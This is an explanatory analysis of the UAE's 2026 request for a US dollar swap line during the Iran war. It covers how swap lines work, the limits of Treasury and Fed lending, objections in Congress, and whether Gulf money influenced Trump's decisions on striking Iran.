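Suppose the UAE's central bank needs $10 billion for three months. The UAE fixes its currency at about 3.67 dirhams to the dollar, so the central bank hands over 36.7 billion dirhams and receives $10 billion. It can lend the dollars to local banks with dollar debts to repay, but it takes the loss if one defaults. After three months it returns the $10 billion with interest ($100 million if the annual rate is 4 percent) and gets its dirhams back at the original exchange rate.

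The United States would lose money only if the UAE failed to return the dollars. Washington would then hold 36.7 billion dirhams, which would be worth $9 billion if the dirham had lost a tenth of its value.

A central bank that owns Treasuries can also raise the same sum by selling them or by using the Federal Reserve's FIMA repo facility, which gives foreign central banks cash in return for Treasuries that they later buy back.

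| Way to raise $10 billion | What the UAE hands over | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| Sell Treasuries | $10 billion of bonds | The UAE owes nothing but no longer has the bonds |
| FIMA repo facility | Slightly more than $10 billion of bonds, as security | It repays the cash with interest and gets the bonds back |
| Swap line | 36.7 billion dirhams | It repays the dollars with interest and gets the dirhams back |

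A single $10 billion sale would hardly affect the Treasury market. But when many foreign institutions need dollars at once, their sales can disrupt markets and push up dollar interest rates, according to Brookings' *What are Federal Reserve swap lines?* Both the repo facility and a swap line let a central bank get dollars without selling Treasuries.

### The UAE's request

On 19 April the Wall Street Journal reported that the governor of the UAE's central bank had met Bessent and Federal Reserve officials in Washington the week before and raised the idea of a swap line. Its unnamed sources said Emirati officials had pointed out that the United States started the war. The officials had also warned that they might have to sell oil in yuan or other currencies if dollars ran short, according to Ma (2026), in *UAE officials reportedly warned they may be forced to use yuan*. Other unnamed people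 told Bloomberg that the UAE had asked informally about help in case the war's effects got worse, according to Treasury & Risk.

Of the reported exchanges, the UAE's yuan warning looks most like an attempt to use money as leverage over Washington. The UAE had the weakest budget reason of the four big Gulf economies to cut its foreign commitments. But the warning was about oil payments, not investments, and it would have been awkward to carry out because the UAE needs dollars to keep the dirham at its fixed rate, and selling oil for yuan would not bring them in directly. Ma also quotes Dan Alamariu, a strategist at the research firm Alpine Macro, who called the idea of the yuan replacing the dollar in the oil trade "far-fetched".

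Trump confirmed on 21 April that he was considering a currency swap with the UAE, and mentioned the $20 billion line Bessent arranged for Argentina in 2025, according to MEED's *Trump confirms UAE currency swap talks*. The same day Al Otaiba, the UAE ambassador, said that any suggestion that the UAE needed outside financial backing "misreads the facts". He listed more than $2 trillion in sovereign investments, over $300 billion in central bank reserves and about $1.5 trillion in bank deposits, according to The National's *US Treasury Secretary says Gulf and Asian allies have requested swap lines* (2026). In May the UAE's trade minister, Thani Al Zeyoudi, called a swap line "an elite matter" and said it was "not about bailing out".

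Bessent told a Senate subcommittee on 22 April that many Gulf allies and some Asian ones had asked for swap lines, but he named only the UAE. He said such lines were meant to keep dollar lending orderly and to stop foreign holders from selling American assets in a rush, according to Treasury & Risk.

That remark is weak evidence that the administration feared a Gulf sell-off, because Bessent was giving the standard reason for having swap lines. He had also wanted them in the region before the war. In July 2025 he told Bloomberg that he hoped to create "a big dollar funding market in the Middle East" and expected the Treasury to offer lines to a group of new countries. Two days after the hearing, he argued on X that more swap lines would strengthen the dollar's international role, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Casts Potential New Swap Lines as Boost to Dollar's Role* (2026).

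Analysts disagreed about what the UAE wanted. Brad Setser of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the UAE was telling the administration that it was unhappy about bearing the war's costs, according to Axios' *Why Gulf countries are seeking dollar help*. Vishal Khanduja of Morgan Stanley saw the request as a precaution against a future cash shortage, and thought it became public because it would reassure investors. Rachel Ziemba of the Center for a New American Security thought it was more likely a symbol of the UAE's commitment to the United States. Setser's interpretation fits the pressure explanation and Khanduja's a milder form of the budget explanation, but neither claimed to know what Emirati officials intended.

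Analysts at the investment bank Evercore linked swaps most directly to the 2025 pledges, writing that they could help "at the margin" to preserve the Gulf states' ability to make the investments the White House had advertised. Lichfield and Rajaobelina-Phipps (2026), in *What swap, Gulf?*, also thought budget pressure could endanger promised investments, such as the Abu Dhabi state oil company's plan to put tens of billions of dollars into American natural gas. If so, Washington had its own reasons to help, even without a threat.

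### What the Treasury and the Federal Reserve could offer

Bessent could approve only a fairly small swap himself. The Federal Reserve could provide as many dollars as the UAE might need, but the administration could not order it to do so.

| | Treasury | Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Where the dollars come from | The Exchange Stabilization Fund | The Fed creates them |
| Amount readily available | About $43 billion | No fixed limit |
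| Who decides | The Treasury secretary, without a vote in Congress | The committee that sets interest rates |
| Usual reason | Support for a particular country | Preventing a dollar shortage that could hurt the US economy |
| Example | Argentina, $20 billion, 2025 | Permanent lines with Canada, Japan, Britain, Switzerland and the euro area |

Reports that the Treasury's fund held about $219 billion were accurate but misleading, because much of that was in special drawing rights, an IMF reserve asset that is more complicated to use for a swap. Lichfield and Rajaobelina-Phipps counted $23.5 billion in Treasuries and $19.3 billion in foreign currencies and securities, a total of $42.8 billion. The fund also had agreements with Argentina for up to $20 billion and Mexico for up to $9 billion. If both countries drew the full amount, less than $14 billion would remain, about 5 percent of the UAE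 central bank's reserves.

The "math problem" in Semafor's *Questions swirl over UAE currency swap* (2026) is that another $14 billion, or even $43 billion, would not save a country that had used up $300 billion of reserves. Setser told Semafor that the repo facility would suit the UAE better. The UAE held $114.1 billion of Treasuries at the end of March, though its central bank would not have owned all of them.

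The Fed had lent on the necessary scale before, when other central banks' use of its swap lines peaked at more than $580 billion in December 2008. But its officials justified those lines by the risk that a dollar shortage abroad would damage American banks, and transcripts of their 2007 and 2008 meetings show no explicit discussion of geopolitics, according to Axios' *How a swap line for Persian Gulf allies would break*. Using a swap line to reward the UAE for its support in a war would be new.

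Mark Sobel, a former Treasury official, argued in OMFIF's *US-UAE swap would be political, not financial* (2026) that a Fed swap line should be "an absolute non-starter". He thought a Treasury swap was probably legal but unwise, since much poorer countries would ask for the same treatment and Washington would have to choose among its friends. Mazarei and Obstfeld (2026), in *Taking geopolitically motivated US swap lines too far would harm the dollar*, preferred that the Treasury handle lending with a geopolitical purpose so that the Fed could concentrate on global financial stability.

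Kevin Warsh, Trump's choice to lead the Fed, was more open to working with the administration. He wrote during his confirmation that Fed officials were not entitled to "the same special deference" on international finance as on interest rates. He had taken over by mid-June, when the UAE still had no agreement, according to *Trump turned the dollar into a foreign policy tool* (Bove, 2026). By early December neither government had announced one. The UAE got easier access to American chips in July, but the administration had tied chip sales to Emirati investment since before the war.

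### Objections in Congress

Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator from Maryland, gave the best-documented congressional reaction at Bessent's hearing. He complained that Americans were already paying more than a billion dollars a day for the war, as well as higher petrol prices, and that the UAE now wanted a swap line too. He also raised the Trump family's business with the Emirates. A senior Emirati official had invested $500 million in World Liberty Financial, and $2 billion of its stablecoin had been used to invest in the crypto exchange Binance. Bessent denied any link between those deals and the swap, according to Al Jazeera's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent says Gulf, Asian allies request swap lines* (2026).

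Van Hollen could not block a Treasury swap on his own, but his questions showed the political damage it might cause. The UAE's ties to Trump may have made him more willing to help, but they also made it easier for his opponents to portray the help as a favour. CNN reported in March that several Republicans would refuse further funding for the war unless the White House explained its strategy, though their complaint was about American spending, not Gulf investment.

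### Iranian money for Gulf repairs

In June the administration considered having Iran pay for the damage. A source told CBS News that Washington would make Iranian assets available to Gulf allies for repairs after any future Iranian attacks, and that Bessent was looking for a way to cover existing damage too (Anzalone, 2026, *Treasury Department Says Iranian Assets Will Be Used to Rebuild Gulf States*). The source did not make clear which assets. The United States had seized several Iranian tankers and, together with its allies, had frozen billions of dollars of Iranian funds.

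The plan conflicted with the peace talks, because Iran wanted $24 billion of its frozen money back as part of a deal. The $24 billion was less than Rystad Energy's estimate for energy repairs alone. If Bessent had the same funds in mind, Washington could not return all of them to Iran and also spend them on Gulf repairs.

Days later, on 12 June, Mills, Rashad and Ghaddar (2026) reported in *Exclusive-UAE to unlock billions of dollars for Iran, sources say* that the UAE had agreed to release billions of dollars for Iran. They described this as a tactical shift after weeks of Iranian attacks. The UAE evidently hoped that giving Iran access to money would reduce the attacks, regardless of Bessent's plans. There is no public record of a Gulf government receiving Iranian assets for repairs.

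### What Gulf governments asked Trump to do about the war

If the review put pressure on Washington, Trump would be expected to move towards diplomacy or offer the Gulf more protection. Comparing his decisions with what Gulf governments wanted at the time would test this.

| Date (2026) | What Gulf governments wanted | What Trump did |
|---|---|---|
| February | Restraint | Attacked Iran on 28 February |
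| Late March | Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Kuwait and Bahrain: more fighting; Qatar and Oman: diplomacy | Agreed to a ceasefire that began on 8 April |
| 18 May | Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE: no new strike | Called off a strike planned for the next day |
| June | Limits on Iran's missiles and allied militias | Signed a deal that did not address either |
| 1–2 August | Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE: a deal instead of an attack | Called off a large attack |
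| Late August | De-escalation | Resumed strikes |

The April ceasefire began 13 days after Politico reported that Gulf states were a couple of weeks from bringing money home, so the timing fits a financial threat very well. But Saudi Arabia and the UAE, the two governments with the most to invest, were asking for the war to continue, and the UAE even wanted a ground invasion, according to Madhani and colleagues. Qatar preferred diplomacy and had lost most of its gas income, so it could have been pressing for peace for financial reasons. Trump also had his own reasons to stop, including weak public support and the war's effect on the world economy.

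Economic damage did not necessarily make Gulf rulers want a quick peace. Cook argued that they needed Trump to remove the Iranian regime because it would otherwise remain a threat to their development model. A short war that ended Iran's attacks for good might have been better for tourism and investment than an early truce that left its missiles in place. A senior European official told the Washington Post that Gulf leaders changed their minds shortly before the April talks, when they realised that the regime would survive and would not reopen Hormuz. The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted the Post's August report of the interview as *Frustration with Trump grows among U.S.'s Persian Gulf allies, officials say*.

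By May the Gulf allies were pushing for a deal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Says Iran Strike Called Off After Gulf Allies Appealed* (2026). Trump said on 18 May that the leaders of Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE had asked him to hold off on a planned strike on Iran, and that "serious negotiations" were under way. Price (2026), in *Trump says he's called off Iran strike planned for Tuesday*, noted that Trump had not previously disclosed the planned strike and had repeatedly set deadlines for Iran and then backed down. He may have wanted to postpone the attack anyway, and the Gulf request gave him a convenient reason.

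The June deal gave the Gulf states only part of what they had asked for. In March, Saudi Arabia had wanted a settlement that neutralised Iran's nuclear programme, destroyed its ballistic missiles, ended its support for armed groups abroad and prevented it from closing Hormuz again. The deal provided for reopening the strait but left the nuclear programme to later talks. Bader Al-Saif, a historian at Kuwait University, told the Post that the agreement was "a joke" because it ignored the missiles and the armed groups. Gulf governments could have wanted the fighting to end and still disliked these terms, so the deal is poor evidence that they had bought influence over American policy. US forces were striking Iran again three weeks after the signing.

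### The August phone call

The strongest evidence of Gulf influence comes from the first weekend of August. Trump said he had planned "the biggest attack since World War II" for Sunday 2 August and cancelled it after hearing from Gulf leaders and unnamed Iranian officials. He had spoken to the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, the day before. A person briefed on the call said the prince had warned that Iran might respond by hitting Gulf states, with severe effects on the global economy (Madhani and Magdy, 2026, *After canceling Iran strikes, Trump says negotiations will resume Monday afternoon*). Trump told reporters that Gulf leaders had preferred a deal "because you don't know where these attacks lead".

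The prince made an economic argument, but neither Trump nor the person briefed on the call mentioned Saudi investments. The threat to the world economy was that Iran might damage oil and gas plants, a risk that would have worried Trump even if Saudi Arabia had owned nothing in the United States.

Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told Ahmed that no Arab state had threatened to withdraw its investments from the United States. Politico's report does not necessarily contradict him, since a government can warn that it may have to bring money home without threatening to do so as punishment. Leber also might not have known about a private threat. But he thought investments give a government influence only if it is willing to cut them off, and the Gulf states were still signing large American deals.

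Gulf officials were considering other ways to show their anger. According to the Post, some had begun to question whether they should keep hosting large American bases, and Saudi Arabia had just signed a mutual defence agreement with Turkey and Pakistan. A senior European official called the agreement "a signal to the U.S." A White House official replied that Trump had "extraordinary relationships" with all his Gulf partners. The Gulf states still depended on American weapons and intelligence, and one Gulf official told the Post that "we cannot say no to the United States".

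The August reprieve ended after about four weeks, when US forces struck Iran again, citing an imminent threat to civilian ships in the Strait of Hormuz. Within hours, Iran fired missiles at American forces in Jordan. Anna Jacobs Khalaf, a fellow at AGSI, said Gulf states would keep lobbying for de-escalation but were "under no illusions anymore about their influence with Trump".
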